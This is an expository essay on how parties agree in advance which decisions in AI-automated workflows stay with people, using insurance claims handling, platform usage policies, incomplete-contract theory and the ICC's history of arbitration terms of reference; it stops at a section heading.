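# Agreeing in advance which decisions stay with people in automated workflows

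## What is being agreed, and between whom

When two parties share a piece of work and hand part of it to an AI system, they can agree in advance which decisions the system may take and which a person must take. Such agreements appear in outsourcing contracts, collective agreements between employers and unions, procedural documents in arbitrations, and AI companies' terms of use for their models. The need for them has become more pressing with AI agents, which are AI systems that act in software or in the world as well as answering questions. A person can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but an agent with access to a payment system may send money before anyone notices the mistake.

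A *reserved decision* is a decision that the parties agree, or the law requires, a person must make. A *delegated task* is a task that the AI system may carry out under the agreement without a person's approval each time. The *boundary* is the agreed line between delegated tasks and reserved decisions.

### Tasks and decisions in one workflow

Summarising an insurance claim is a task, but refusing the claim is a decision, because it settles whether the policyholder gets any money and somebody has to answer for it. The distinction is harder to draw in a real process, where the decision depends mostly on information the tasks produce.

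In Australia, the German insurer Allianz uses AI agents to process claims for food spoiled in power cuts, most of them under 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the process. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check that the policy covers spoiled food, that there was bad weather, and that there are no signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount, and an audit agent then writes a summary for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The employee receives the file within five minutes of the customer submitting the claim.

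A person decides, but only after the AI agents have proposed the sum and selected what goes into the summary. Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the outcome. The Allianz employee has formal authority over the payout. How much real authority she has depends on whether she ever checks the information behind the summary and disagrees with it.

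One company can also draw the boundary between human and automated decisions in different places. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, possible rejections in the Australian scheme go to experienced claims handlers, while the group processed 49.7% of German pet insurance claims in 2025 with no person involved.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds anyone who uses the company's Claude models, draws a more exact line. When a model is used for "determining the outcome of a claim", a qualified person with authority to change the result must meaningfully review it. Such review is not required for internal summarising and drafting, or for carrying out a decision that a person has already made. Where the law permits, a user may also let an AI agent pay a claim without review, but only if the result is wholly favourable to the claimant. An offer of any reduced amount, even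 95% of the claim, still needs review.

### The parties

Customers and suppliers were agreeing who decides what long before AI agents existed. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has a standard contract between insurers and the outside companies that handle their claims, the *Third Party Administrator Agreement*, which is old enough to provide for notice by fax. It lets the claims company settle claims up to a stated limit, but requires it to send every proposed denial of coverage to the insurers for instructions. Williamson County's *Third Party Claims Administration Agreement* (2023), from Texas, has a similar limit on settlements. Both contracts divide decisions between the staff of two organisations. An AI agent adds another division, between the supplier's staff and the agent, which older wording may not cover. Fort Bend County's *Addendum to Cannon Cochran Management Services, Inc.'s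 Agreement* (2026), also from Texas, forbids either party to "delegate any performance" of the contract, but it is unclear whether a claims company that uses an AI agent has delegated anything.

Employers and unions also bargain over which decisions stay with people. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that an arbitrator found management at the news organisation Politico had broken its collective agreement by launching two AI products, one of which summarised live political events, without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse* gives the notice period as 60 days. Both accounts come from the union side.

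The terms between a platform and its users are unusual because the platform writes them alone and can revise them. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, users may not automate high-stakes actions in insurance, among other areas, without human review. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI lists no exception for payments in the customer's favour. These terms also limit what users can agree with others. An insurer and a claims company might both be willing to let an AI agent refuse claims without review, but if the agent runs on an OpenAI or Anthropic model, the claims company has already promised not to allow that.

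The two sides in an arbitration and the arbitrators also need to agree on the use of AI. Understanding their position requires some knowledge of how arbitration works.

### Arbitration in outline

Arbitration is a private way of deciding disputes, and it requires consent. A claimant can sue an unwilling opponent in court but cannot force one into arbitration without an agreement to arbitrate. Fort Bend County struck binding arbitration out of its contract, so a dispute there goes to negotiation, then to non-binding mediation, then to court. Parties who consent choose a *tribunal*, the arbitrator or arbitrators who decide the dispute. In the optional clause of the Lloyd's form, each side appoints one arbitrator and those two select a third, by lot if they cannot agree. All three must be active or retired claims staff or loss adjusters with no tie to either side. The tribunal's binding decision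 is the *award*, which a court can annul, or *set aside*, only on narrow grounds. Many of the concepts come from UNCITRAL's *Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration*, a template statute that the United Nations commission adopted in 1985. Under Article 34, setting aside is the only recourse to a court against an award (UNCITRAL, 1985). The grounds include an invalid arbitration agreement, a failure to give a party proper notice, and a procedure that departs from what the parties agreed. A court can also act of its own accord where the law does not allow arbitrators to decide that kind of dispute, or where the award violates public policy.

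Early in a case, the tribunal and the parties usually hold a *case management conference*, where they settle how the arbitration will run. They may also sign *terms of reference*, a document that records the parties, their claims, the issues and the procedure. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) required this document in its cases for a century, until June 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration Terms of Reference* (2026) suggests using it to settle what AI may do, and lists likely topics, including permitted uses, disclosure, human oversight, confidentiality and cost. In January 2026, the firm thought that few parties or arbitrators had such clauses yet.

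### Why settle the boundary beforehand

The agreement matters partly because the insurer relies on it. An insurer that knows a person will read every refusal can tell its policyholders so, and can hire and train staff for it. If the claims company can change which decisions stay with people whenever it likes, the insurer can't guarantee what it has told its policyholders.

When one party's consent is needed, it can use that consent to extract a share of the value that another party's earlier investment created. This is called *hold-up*. Suppose a claims company spends heavily on connecting its AI agent to one insurer's records, and only then asks for permission to let the agent settle small claims. The insurer can now demand half the savings in return for permission, because the money is already spent and the connection works only with that insurer. A claims company that expects this may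 never build the connection.

It also matters when the parties consent. ICC guidance forbids a tribunal to delegate its decision-making to an administrative secretary, but courts have tolerated secretaries drafting awards as long as the parties had a chance to comment beforehand. Crowell expects early agreement on AI to protect awards in the same way. Because this argument rests on an analogy with human secretaries, a cautious tribunal would not rely on it too heavily.

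The agreement also covers accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. Under the framework, the parties would negotiate monitoring and set remedies for failure before the work starts. Agreeing in advance matters because, after a failure, each party has an interest in remembering the boundary differently.

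Tomašev and colleagues use the term "delegation overhead" for the combined effort of negotiating, writing the contract and verifying the work, and they accept that it can outweigh the value of a short, low-stakes, predictable task. A tight boundary also slows work for as long as it is in force. A columnist at WorkCompCentral, a trade publication on workers' compensation, describes human claims adjusters whose authority stopped at $10,000 and who spent so much time seeking approvals that they could hardly do the job. An agreement also reflects the parties' view of what an AI system can do on the day they sign, and that view may seem too generous or too strict a year later. Parties can therefore include a *review clause*, which sets out when and how they will reconsider the boundary.

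### The insurance case

The rest of this discussion uses a hypothetical example. An insurer hires a claims company whose AI agent handles 10,000 property claims a month. Each claim passes through up to seven steps.

| Step | A typical error | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake: the agent logs the claim and opens a file | It attaches the claim to the wrong policy | The policyholder, who waits |
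| 2. Document check: it reads invoices, photographs and reports | It overlooks a repair invoice | Nobody yet; the error travels on to coverage and amount |
| 3. Coverage: it compares the damage with the policy | It reads an exclusion too widely or too narrowly | The policyholder if too widely, the insurer if too narrowly |
| 4. Amount: it values the damage | It values the damage too low or too high | The policyholder if too low, the insurer if too high |
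| 5. Fraud referral: it sends suspicious claims to investigators | It refers an honest claim or passes a false one | The honest policyholder, through delay and suspicion; the insurer, which pays the false claim |
| 6. Refusal: it tells the policyholder that the insurer will not pay | It refuses a valid claim | The policyholder, and the insurer too if the policyholder contests the refusal and wins |
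| 7. Settlement: it agrees a sum with the policyholder and pays | It pays the wrong person, or closes the claim for too little | The insurer for the wrong payment; the policyholder for the shortfall |

Intake and the document check are clearly tasks, and refusal is a decision. The two companies will argue over coverage, amount and fraud referral, because each can look like preparation while determining most of what follows. The policyholder appears in nearly every row of the last column but takes no part in the negotiation.

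The contract allocates losses between the two companies. Under the Lloyd's form, the claims company pays for losses caused by its own acts, unless it acted on the insurers' express instructions. That exception does not apply if the instructions were based on bad advice from the claims company. This matters a good deal for AI, because if the insurer's employee orders a refusal after reading the agent's faulty summary, the claims company still bears the loss, even though a person made the reserved decision. The two companies in the invented contract adopt this rule.

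They could have chosen other terms. Fort Bend County makes its claims company liable for negligence. Williamson County accepted an indemnity that covers only breach of contract, gross negligence and intentional misconduct, with liability capped at $250,000 for a single claim and $1 million overall. Caps like these suit a human adjuster's occasional large mistakes better than an AI agent's repeated small ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent overpays 1% of 10,000 monthly claims by $2,000 each, for a total of $200,000 a month. Each overpayment is far below the single-claim cap, but even if the claims company were liable for all of them, its liability would reach the overall cap after five months and the insurer would bear the remaining losses.

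The staff time needed for review is just as easy to work out. To use made-up figures, suppose the agent proposes 800 refusals a month and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one. Reserving refusals for people would then take 200 hours of staff time a month. Reserving the outcome of all 10,000 claims would take 2,500 hours, or roughly sixteen full-time employees.

The remaining terms concern situations the contract doesn't cover. Sooner or later a claim arrives that neither company foresaw, perhaps one that a policyholder's own AI agent has filed and is ready to negotiate. An *incomplete contract* leaves open what each party must do in some situations that may arise, and the *residual control right* is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If the companies have not said who holds that right, a *default rule*, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise, may fill the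 gap. The procedural provisions of the UNCITRAL text are largely default rules for arbitration.

A *mandatory rule* is a legal rule that the parties cannot set aside by agreement. Fort Bend County deleted every promise to indemnify its claims company, on the ground that Texas law does not let a county make one. Williamson County kept such a promise but added "to the extent permitted by the law". A fact is *verifiable* when a party can prove it to a court or arbitrator. Both companies may know that the reviewer approves refusals without opening the file, but the insurer may be unable to prove it unless the software records what she opened and for how long.

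Companies in this position first need to see why no list of decisions can be complete. Arbitration has used terms of reference for a century, and that experience helps show what an early written record can and cannot settle. Next, the companies set aside the decisions that the law already reserves for people, since bargaining over those is wasted effort, and choose which of the others to reserve. They then write the result into the contract and the software's permissions, and once the agent is running, they check that the people named in the contract really make the decisions. They must also deal with claims the agreement doesn't cover, and renegotiate when a better AI system makes one company want to move the boundary between human and automated decisions. The rules for that renegotiation are best set at the start, using tools such as review clauses and staged handovers. The last question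 is how far the evidence supports each step.

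## Why no list of decisions can be complete

The insurer and the claims company can't foresee everything the AI agent might do, so any list they write at signing, marking each action for the agent or for a person, will be incomplete. Firms have this problem even when they trade much simpler things. Oliver Hart, a founder of the theory of incomplete contracts, gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two firms can fix the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years, but events will occur that they could not foresee. Coal at least remains the same product, while the claims company can replace the model behind its agent from one month to the next, and a list written for the old model may not fit the new one.

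### Three sources of incompleteness

In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) lists the reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts. The parties may not foresee a situation, may be unable to describe it, or may find it too costly to write down. The terms may also depend on a fact that a court cannot establish.

All three appear in the insurance case. Suppose that six months into the contract, the claims company installs a new model, and the agent can now telephone builders and bargain over repair prices. The list covers valuing damage and agreeing a sum with the policyholder, but not bargaining with builders, because nobody at the negotiation imagined the agent doing it.

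The obstacle at the coverage step is the time that negotiation takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim can involve any of 12 causes of damage, 8 kinds of building, 10 conditions of the paperwork and 5 levels of suspected fraud. That makes 4,800 combinations, all of them foreseeable. At 15 minutes of negotiation each, the companies would need 1,200 hours to agree on who decides each one.

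A contract can depend on a fact that nobody can prove. For example, a clause might let the agent settle "straightforward" claims. Experienced staff at both companies may know that a particular burst-pipe claim was not straightforward because the policyholder kept changing the story on the phone, but an arbitrator who sees only the file could not tell. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, a review of the field, notes that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. Parties therefore often write simple contracts, expect to renegotiate once they know more, and rely on reputation and repeated dealings in the meantime.

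More drafting time would reduce the coverage problem, and better record-keeping would help with the burst pipe, but neither would have put the telephone calls on the list. Some gaps are also deliberate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that a party may keep quiet about a contingency to protect its private information.

### Choosing a set of acts instead of one act

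One way round the problem is to leave the act open and agree who will choose it. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modelled this by comparing two contracts. Under a sales contract the buyer pays for one specific act, whereas under an employment contract the worker takes a wage and lets the employer choose the act later from an agreed set. *Complexity and Contract* summarises the advantage of the employment contract as letting the decision wait until the uncertainty has gone. The danger is that the employer will choose an act that is bad for the worker, and Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe Simon's argument as a trade-off between flexibility and this kind of abuse.

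The trade-off involves B, an act's value to the employer, and C, its cost to the worker. Under a sales contract, the parties choose today the act with the highest expected B − C. Under an employment contract, the employer waits until B is known, then picks the act with the highest B, ignoring C because the wage is already fixed.

Suppose an insurer needs a human adjuster to inspect roofs or read files. Each day, one task is worth $500 to the insurer and the other $300, and each is equally likely to be the more valuable one. Either task costs the adjuster $200 in effort. A contract for roof inspections alone yields an average joint gain of $400 − $200 = $200 a day. A contract that lets the insurer choose the task each morning yields $500 − $200 = $300.

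Suppose the contract also let the insurer order night call-outs, which are worth $520 a day to the insurer but cost the adjuster $450. The insurer would order them every time, and the joint gain would fall to $70. The adjuster would foresee this and demand at least $450 a day, so both sides do better if the contract leaves call-outs out. In Simon's model, a rational employer would therefore accept limits on its authority.

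An AI delegation has the same structure. The insurer agrees to a set of acts the agent may take and leaves the choice among them until each claim arrives. Delegated tasks make up the set, the boundary is its edge, and reserved decisions lie outside it.

The resemblance is imperfect because in Simon's model the side that pays also chooses, while here software run by the paid side chooses. *Employee or Contractor?* (Raith, 2023) comes closer by extending Simon's definition to an employer who delegates the choice of task to the worker. Delegating the choice also reverses the danger. If the claims company earns a flat fee for each closed file, it gains from an agent that overpays claims instead of arguing, and the insurer bears the cost. An act that saves the claims company $20 and costs the insurer $400 belongs outside the set for the same reason as the night call-outs.

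Incentives also work differently for software. Raith assumes that no court will enforce an employer's authority, so the worker obeys only because the job pays enough to be worth keeping. Software has no job to lose, so the insurer has to direct any reward or penalty at the claims company, which can lose its contract.

Raith also disputes the usual claim that authority adapts to change better than a market does. An independent IT specialist will manage a client's database instead of its website if that is what the client needs today, just as an employee would. Unlike an employee, the specialist can refuse or ask for more money. On this view, a standing delegation gives the insurer little extra adaptability, but it avoids negotiating a price and consent for each of 10,000 claims a month, when some of those negotiations would fail because neither side knows the other's true costs or benefits.

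Simon's approach still requires the parties to describe the set. If the contract lets the agent "agree the amount of a claim", the companies can argue about whether that includes bargaining with a builder.

### What it costs to write things down

The companies still have to decide how precisely to describe the set. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) treat incompleteness as a result of the cost of describing the world and the parties' behaviour. They distinguish two forms: *rigidity*, where a contract's obligations depend too little on circumstances, and *discretion*, where the contract does not specify behaviour in enough detail.

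The existing terms for insurance work include a rigid rule and one that leaves room for discretion. The Lloyd's rule on denials is rigid, since it applies whether $50 or $500,000 is at stake. Anthropic's usage policy depends more on circumstances because it makes an exception for fully favourable payments, but the reviewer still has to judge how much reading counts as meaningful review.

A simplified model shows when each form makes sense. Let g be the yearly gain if the claims company always does the right thing about some matter, such as sending a surveyor. Let p be the share of claims for which the usual action is wrong, and let c be the cost of describing one act or condition. Assume, pessimistically, that the company never does the right thing without a clause.

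| Clause | Example | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| None (discretion) | The claims company decides whether to send a surveyor | 0 |
| Rigid | Send a surveyor | (1 − p)g − c |
| Contingent | Send a surveyor unless the photographs show all the damage | g − 2c |

The condition is worth adding when pg is greater than c, that is, when the flat rule's mistakes cost more than the extra drafting. Suppose, for illustration, that c is $5,000. If the usual action is wrong for 10% of claims, the companies should write no rule for matters worth less than about $5,600 a year, a flat rule for those worth between that and $50,000, and a conditional rule for those worth more. If it is wrong for 40% of claims, flat rules make sense only between about $8,300 and $12,500, and if it is wrong for 50%, they never make sense.

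A fast-changing AI system raises p, because a rule that suited the agent in January may be wrong for much of its work by December. The companies should then leave more small matters open and spend their drafting time on conditions for the large ones. Using language models to draft clauses lowers c, though probably by less than it seems, since people at both companies still have to read and agree to each clause.

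How often a situation recurs also affects how much detail is worth writing into a contract. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) presents a second model, in which the parties can write a new contract at any point. They can avoid describing future circumstances by contracting for each occasion as it comes. A conditional clause can still be cheaper, because the parties pay to write it once and use it many times. With 10,000 claims a month, even a condition that is expensive to write costs little per claim. For something that may happen once a year, the companies can reasonably keep a simple rule and agree an exception when they need one.

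### The case that gaps need not matter

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, show that in a large class of models the parties lose nothing by being unable to describe the future, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. They reason that people care about events only for the resulting gains and losses, so parties who cannot describe future events can write the contract in terms of those gains and losses and fill in the physical details later.

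Their simplest illustration also fits the insurance case. Suppose the insurer will want one new function from the agent next year, but nobody can say today what it will be. The right function will be worth $50,000 to the insurer, and any other will be worth nothing. The companies can agree that next year the claims company will describe a function, and the insurer will either accept it and pay $50,000 or reject it and pay nothing. The claims company then has a strong incentive to offer the right one. A payment at signing can divide the gain however the companies like.

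The general result, the *irrelevance theorem*, depends on several assumptions:

- The parties can attach probabilities to their possible gains and losses, and they start with the same probabilities.
- When the time comes, both parties know what has happened, including each other's costs and benefits.
- A court can check whether a proposed action is feasible.
- The parties can describe at least one fallback in advance, such as not trading.
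- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate or, failing that, they are risk-averse, meaning that they dislike a gamble even when its average result is zero.
- The contract is *welfare-neutral*: it gives the parties the same satisfaction in any two situations that differ only in features they do not care about.

The hard part is getting the parties to tell the truth about their gains and costs. Maskin's 2002 article describes a procedure that does this, and it fits the two companies well. The claims company spends money improving its agent, which raises the agent's value to the insurer, v. The insurer spends money tidying its records, which lowers the claims company's running cost, c (c no longer means the drafting cost above). Both companies will know v and c at the end of the year, but an arbitrator will not. Suppose that v turns out to be 100 and c to be 40, both invented figures in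 thousands of dollars a month.

1. The insurer announces v and the claims company announces c. If nobody objects, the price will be v + c − 70, which is 70 if both are honest. The insurer is tempted to understate v and the claims company to overstate c.
2. The claims company may challenge the insurer's figure. Say the insurer has announced 80. It must pay the claims company a fine of 30, and the claims company then offers it a choice between no service at all and the service at a price of 90. An insurer that really valued the service at 80 would refuse it at 90. One that values it at 100 will take it, and so reveal the lie. The parties then trade at 90.
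3. If the insurer turns the offer down, the challenge has failed, and the claims company pays a fine of 60 to an outsider.
4. If the claims company makes no challenge, the insurer may challenge the figure for c in the same way.
5. If neither side challenges, the parties trade at the price from step 1.

If the insurer lies about v, it now loses 20, because it gains 10 from the trade but pays the fine of 30. Honesty leaves it with 30. Both companies therefore announce the truth, and nobody pays a fine. They also invest the right amounts. If the claims company spends another 5 on its agent and raises v by 8, the price goes up by 8 and the company keeps the difference. The insurer benefits in the same way from lowering c. Nobody has to describe in advance what the agent will be able to do.

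Maskin does not suggest that companies sign contracts like this, although he notes that auctions and options follow a similar logic. Maskin and Tirole also give a shorter version, in which one party proposes an action and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. Because the threat of the full procedure keeps the proposal fair, the parties would normally describe only one action.

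The theorem has a limit that matters for AI. Failing to foresee a detail does leave the parties with a worse contract when that detail would have been evidence of effort. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose product comes out blue if he has worked and red if he has shirked. The buyer does not care about the colour, but if the parties had foreseen it, they could have made payment depend on it, and the worker would have carried no risk. Because they did not, they have to base payment on quality, which depends partly on luck.

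### Renegotiation and small mistakes

The objection that has drawn the most attention concerns the fine of 60. Just before the claims company pays it to an outsider, both companies would gain by cancelling it and sharing the money. If they would split it equally, an insurer caught lying can turn down the service at 90, which makes a valid challenge fail, and collect 30 instead of the 10 it would gain from trading. The claims company foresees this and does not challenge, so the lie succeeds and the insurer pays 50 for a service that should have cost it 70.

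Hart and Moore (1999) wrote *Foundations of incomplete contracts* partly in answer to Maskin and Tirole. Their model was meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis, and Ilya Segal published a related one the same year. Maskin explains that in both models the parties cannot promise not to renegotiate and the number of possible situations is vast. Under those conditions, the parties do as well with no contract at all as with elaborate procedures.

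Maskin proposes replacing the fine with a gamble. If a challenge fails, the challenger either pays a large sum to the other party or receives the same sum from it, with equal probability. The other party therefore gains nothing on average by making the challenge fail, but the sum can be made large enough to deter a risk-averse challenger. The logic holds, but few boards would agree to stake millions on a random number to settle what an AI agent is worth.

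Others have disputed the assumptions behind the negative results. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, argue that Hart and Moore implicitly let one party extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. Without that assumption, a simple option for the buyer produces the best outcome however complex the situation becomes. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* reaches a similar conclusion by modelling renegotiation as bargaining with no fixed end. One party sets the terms of trade, and the other holds an option that never expires. An efficient outcome generally exists, but it is one of several possible outcomes. For the two companies, much depends on whether either could believably threaten to switch off the agent when doing so would hurt both.

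A later objection seems more damaging because it does not depend on renegotiation. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation under Information Perturbations*, studied procedures of this type when the parties' information is very slightly unreliable. Suppose each company reads v from its own monthly report, and each report is wrong one time in a thousand. The claims company sees 100 and the insurer announces 80. If insurers normally tell the truth, the claims company must conclude that this insurer's report was wrong and that the insurer believes v is 80. Such an insurer would turn down the service at 90, so a challenge would fail and cost the claims company 60. The claims company therefore stays silent. But then an insurer that has seen 100 can also announce 80 without being challenged, so insurers no longer have a reason to tell the truth. Making the errors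 rarer does not solve the problem as long as they remain possible.

Tirole (1999) pointed out a tension in the standard models, which assume that people are rational enough to calculate the expected results of every investment, yet face large costs in foreseeing or describing events. Maskin accepts that it may be too much to expect real parties to forecast their payoffs. He thinks limited rationality could better explain why contracts are incomplete, though no useful model of limited rationality existed when he wrote.

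### When the unknown is what the AI system will be able to do

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model AI agents that act inside their users' online accounts. They list changing agent capabilities among the things that parties can hardly specify in advance. They take the incompleteness as given and ask who should have control. Maskin and Tirole accept this approach as long as economists remember that it is a shortcut. The irrelevance theorem is still useful here because each of its assumptions can be compared with what the insurer and the claims company would know.

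The parties can make gains and losses easier to forecast by limiting them. If the payment system enforces a limit of $500 per claim, an agent cannot pay out more than $5 million on 10,000 claims, whichever model runs it. The insurer can therefore know the most it could lose through these payments without knowing what the agent will be able to do. The harm from wrongful refusals has no comparable limit. One such refusal may cause a policyholder to lose a house, and an agent that misreads a single exclusion may refuse hundreds of claims before anyone notices.

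The companies will probably disagree about how fast AI will improve, and the claims company may know more about its supplier's plans. This breaks the theorem's assumption that both companies assign the same probabilities, but may do little harm. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that the theorem would still hold under such disagreement, although the best contract would change.

The assumption that a court can check what is feasible is only partly true. If the insurer says that the agent can read handwritten invoices, it can prove this by having the agent read one. A claim that the agent cannot do something is much harder for an arbitrator to check, because a failed demonstration may be due to poor instructions, missing tools, or a claims company that would prefer the agent to fail.

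The least realistic assumption is that both companies will know afterwards how well the agent has performed. Policyholders who accept a wrongful refusal leave no sign of the mistake. If both companies judge the agent by the summaries it writes, they may also make the same error, and no system of challenges can reveal what neither company knows. The result of Aghion and colleagues suggests that even much smaller errors would disrupt the procedure.

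Maskin and Tirole's example of the coloured product also applies here. An experienced supervisor knows the usual signs that a human adjuster is cutting corners, but with a new model, it may take months of use to learn which pattern in the records shows that the claims company skipped its testing. The contract cannot tie payment to a pattern that nobody has yet discovered, so the insurer must pay by results and accept that some of them will be due to luck.

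Even if every assumption held, the theorem would guarantee a good outcome only for the parties who take part in the procedure. Policyholders are not among them, since they announce nothing and cannot challenge anything. The two companies could reach the best possible bargain for themselves while the agent kept refusing valid claims that nobody contests.

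## What a century of terms of reference in arbitration shows

An incomplete list can still be worth writing, and the ICC's century of experience with terms of reference offers some evidence on this.

### How the document grew and shrank

The first version of terms of reference, the ICC's "form of submission", was meant to get round a rule of French law. The Jakarta arbitrator Karen Mills explains in *Terms of Reference* that France and many other civil law countries did not treat an agreement to arbitrate as binding if the parties had made it before a dispute arose. A seller who had signed an arbitration clause could therefore ignore it once the buyer complained. These countries did recognise a *compromis*, an agreement made after the dispute arose that named both the forum and the issues, and the ICC's form was meant to serve as one. Mills dates the form to 1923, while the law firm Pillsbury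 traces it to the rules of 1922.

Enforcement was a worry from the start. The ICC's 1922 rules contained two nearly identical arbitration procedures, one for cases where every party came from a country that enforced awards and one for all other cases.

Under the 1927 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), its Court of Arbitration, which administers cases but leaves the decision to arbitrators, drew up a form and sent it to the parties to sign. The form stated the claims, the points to be decided, the place of arbitration and the arbitrators' powers, and the parties promised in it to comply with the award. If a party had already agreed to ICC arbitration but refused to sign, the Court could order the case to go ahead.

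"Terms of reference" was originally one item on this form. The 1955 revision made it the name of the whole document and had the tribunal draft it. Mills sees a practical benefit in this, because arbitrators who write the document have to study the dispute early. If the parties write it, the arbitrators may miss some issues.

For decades the document also had to define the issues, as the ICC's 1975 and 1988 rules both required. Mills describes how new issues emerge as the case develops and some of the listed ones stop mattering. Suppose a buyer complains that a machine is faulty, and the seller replies that the complaint came too late. If the tribunal agrees with the seller, it doesn't need to decide whether the machine was faulty. But if both questions are on the list, the buyer may challenge the award because the tribunal left one unanswered.

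The ICC's 1998 rules let the tribunal omit the list of issues if it considered one inappropriate. Mills recommends naming only the issues that are certain to be central and adding general wording that allows for others. The 1998 rules also put the timetable in a separate document. Terms of reference are a contract between the parties and the arbitrators, so changing a date in them could require everyone's signature, and a party could cause delay by refusing to sign. A tribunal can change a date in its own order without collecting signatures.

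In 2017 the ICC cut the time for drawing up terms of reference from two months to one. It also introduced an expedited procedure that did not require them. The 2026 rules no longer require them in standard cases either. According to the newsletter *The new 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules* (2026), these rules apply to arbitrations that began on or after 1 June, unless the parties had agreed to use an earlier version.

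### What became of its three functions

*Unveiling the 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules, part 2* (ICC, 2026) lists three functions that terms of reference used to serve. They confirmed that the parties consented to arbitrate, recorded early agreements about procedure, and defined the scope of the dispute.

Consent was the first function of terms of reference to lose importance. Mills, writing while the 1998 rules were in force, reported that most civil law countries, including France, had come to accept arbitration clauses signed before a dispute. The requirement to draw up terms of reference therefore outlived its original purpose by well over a decade. Mills rejects some parties' argument that signing the terms replaced their original agreement to arbitrate, since a tribunal must already have authority over the case before it can draw them up. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Summaries and Issues in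 the ICC Terms of Reference* notes that some Latin American jurisdictions kept the old condition that parties consent after a dispute arises, and a tribunal sitting in one of them may still want a signed document.

Agreements about procedure now belong in the case management conference, which the tribunal must hold within 30 days of receiving the file, and in the first procedural order that follows. The ICC suggests that this order identify the parties, confirm the tribunal's jurisdiction and state the applicable law. Before the change, Crowell recommended agreeing early on terms for the use of AI. Parties who want such terms can ask for them at this stage.

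The third function had also weakened before 2026. According to the ICC, tribunals and parties increasingly avoided detailed lists of issues so early in a case. The scope of the dispute now depends mainly on the claimant's request, the respondent's answer, and a rule that restricts new claims.

### What the expedited cases show

The ICC's main evidence that cases can run without terms of reference comes from its expedited procedure. The ICC has administered more than 1,000 cases under this procedure, and fewer than 25 tribunals (under 2.5%) chose to draw up the document. Claudia Salomon (2026), president of the ICC Court, adds in *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* that these cases have led to almost 600 awards.

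So arbitrators who have a choice rarely use terms of reference in expedited cases. But most of these cases are fairly small. Under the 2021 rules, the expedited procedure applied automatically only to disputes of up to $3 million, and the 2026 rules raise that limit to $4 million. Haridi and Bizard (2026), in *The ICC Introduces Its 2026 Arbitration Rules*, put the median ICC dispute at about $5 million. Salomon mentions parties who opted in with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, but because their disputes suited a streamlined process.

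The choice also belonged to the tribunal, usually a single arbitrator who had six months from the case management conference to deliver an award. In standard cases the terms of reference were due within 30 days, and the ICC often allowed another 30. An arbitrator with so little time had good reason to skip them, even if they might have helped the parties.

The ICC's comparison of its 2021 and 2026 rules (2026) shows that parties in expedited cases still could not freely add claims once the tribunal was in place, an earlier cut-off than in standard cases. The thousand cases are therefore evidence only that arbitration can manage without terms of reference when there is still a cut-off for new claims. The figures also don't show whether omitting the document did any harm. That would require comparing how often courts set aside awards made with and without it.

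### Who can let in a new claim

The rule on new claims has changed more than once, both in when it takes effect and in whose permission a party needs.

| ICC rules | When the restriction begins | What a new claim then needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 and 1988 | Once the terms of reference have fixed the limits of the case | A rider, or written addition, signed by the parties |
| 1998 to 2021, standard cases | Once the parties have signed the terms of reference or the ICC Court has approved them | The tribunal's permission |
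| 2021, expedited cases | Once the tribunal is in place | The tribunal's permission |
| 2026, standard cases | After the first case management conference | The tribunal's permission |

The 1998 change matters most for anyone writing a long-term agreement. Until then, a party needed its opponent's signature to add a claim outside the agreed limits. If adding the claim would cost the claimant $30,000 and a separate arbitration would cost $150,000 (both figures are invented), the opponent could demand up to $120,000 to sign. The ICC removed this form of hold-up by giving the decision to the tribunal.

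Article 25 of the ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* keeps that arrangement. Suppose that two months after the first conference, a claimant in a dispute about faulty goods discovers that the supplier also overcharged for storage.

1. The tribunal first asks whether this is a new claim at all. Pinsent Masons' *A global comparison of international arbitration rules on new claims* reports that a new argument for much the same relief generally does not count as one. ICC tribunals have refused claims that rested on entirely new facts or on a separate contract. The storage charge is probably new.
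2. If the claim is new, the claimant needs the tribunal's permission.
3. The tribunal considers the nature of the claim, the stage of the arbitration, any cost implications and any other relevant circumstances. Article 23 of the 2021 rules had a similar list but did not mention cost.
4. If the tribunal refuses, the claimant can still start another arbitration, with the extra expense that involves.

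The first step is harder without terms of reference. Article 23 restricted only claims that fell "outside the limits" of that document, so the tribunal could compare a claim with an agreed text. Now it has to compare the claim with whatever the parties have written so far.

Other institutions use the opposite default. Under the 2016 rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, a party may amend its claims unless the tribunal considers it inappropriate, for example because of delay or unfairness to the other side. Pinsent Masons finds that tribunals weigh very similar considerations under both sets of rules, so the choice of default may matter less than it appears.

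### When a tribunal exceeds its mandate

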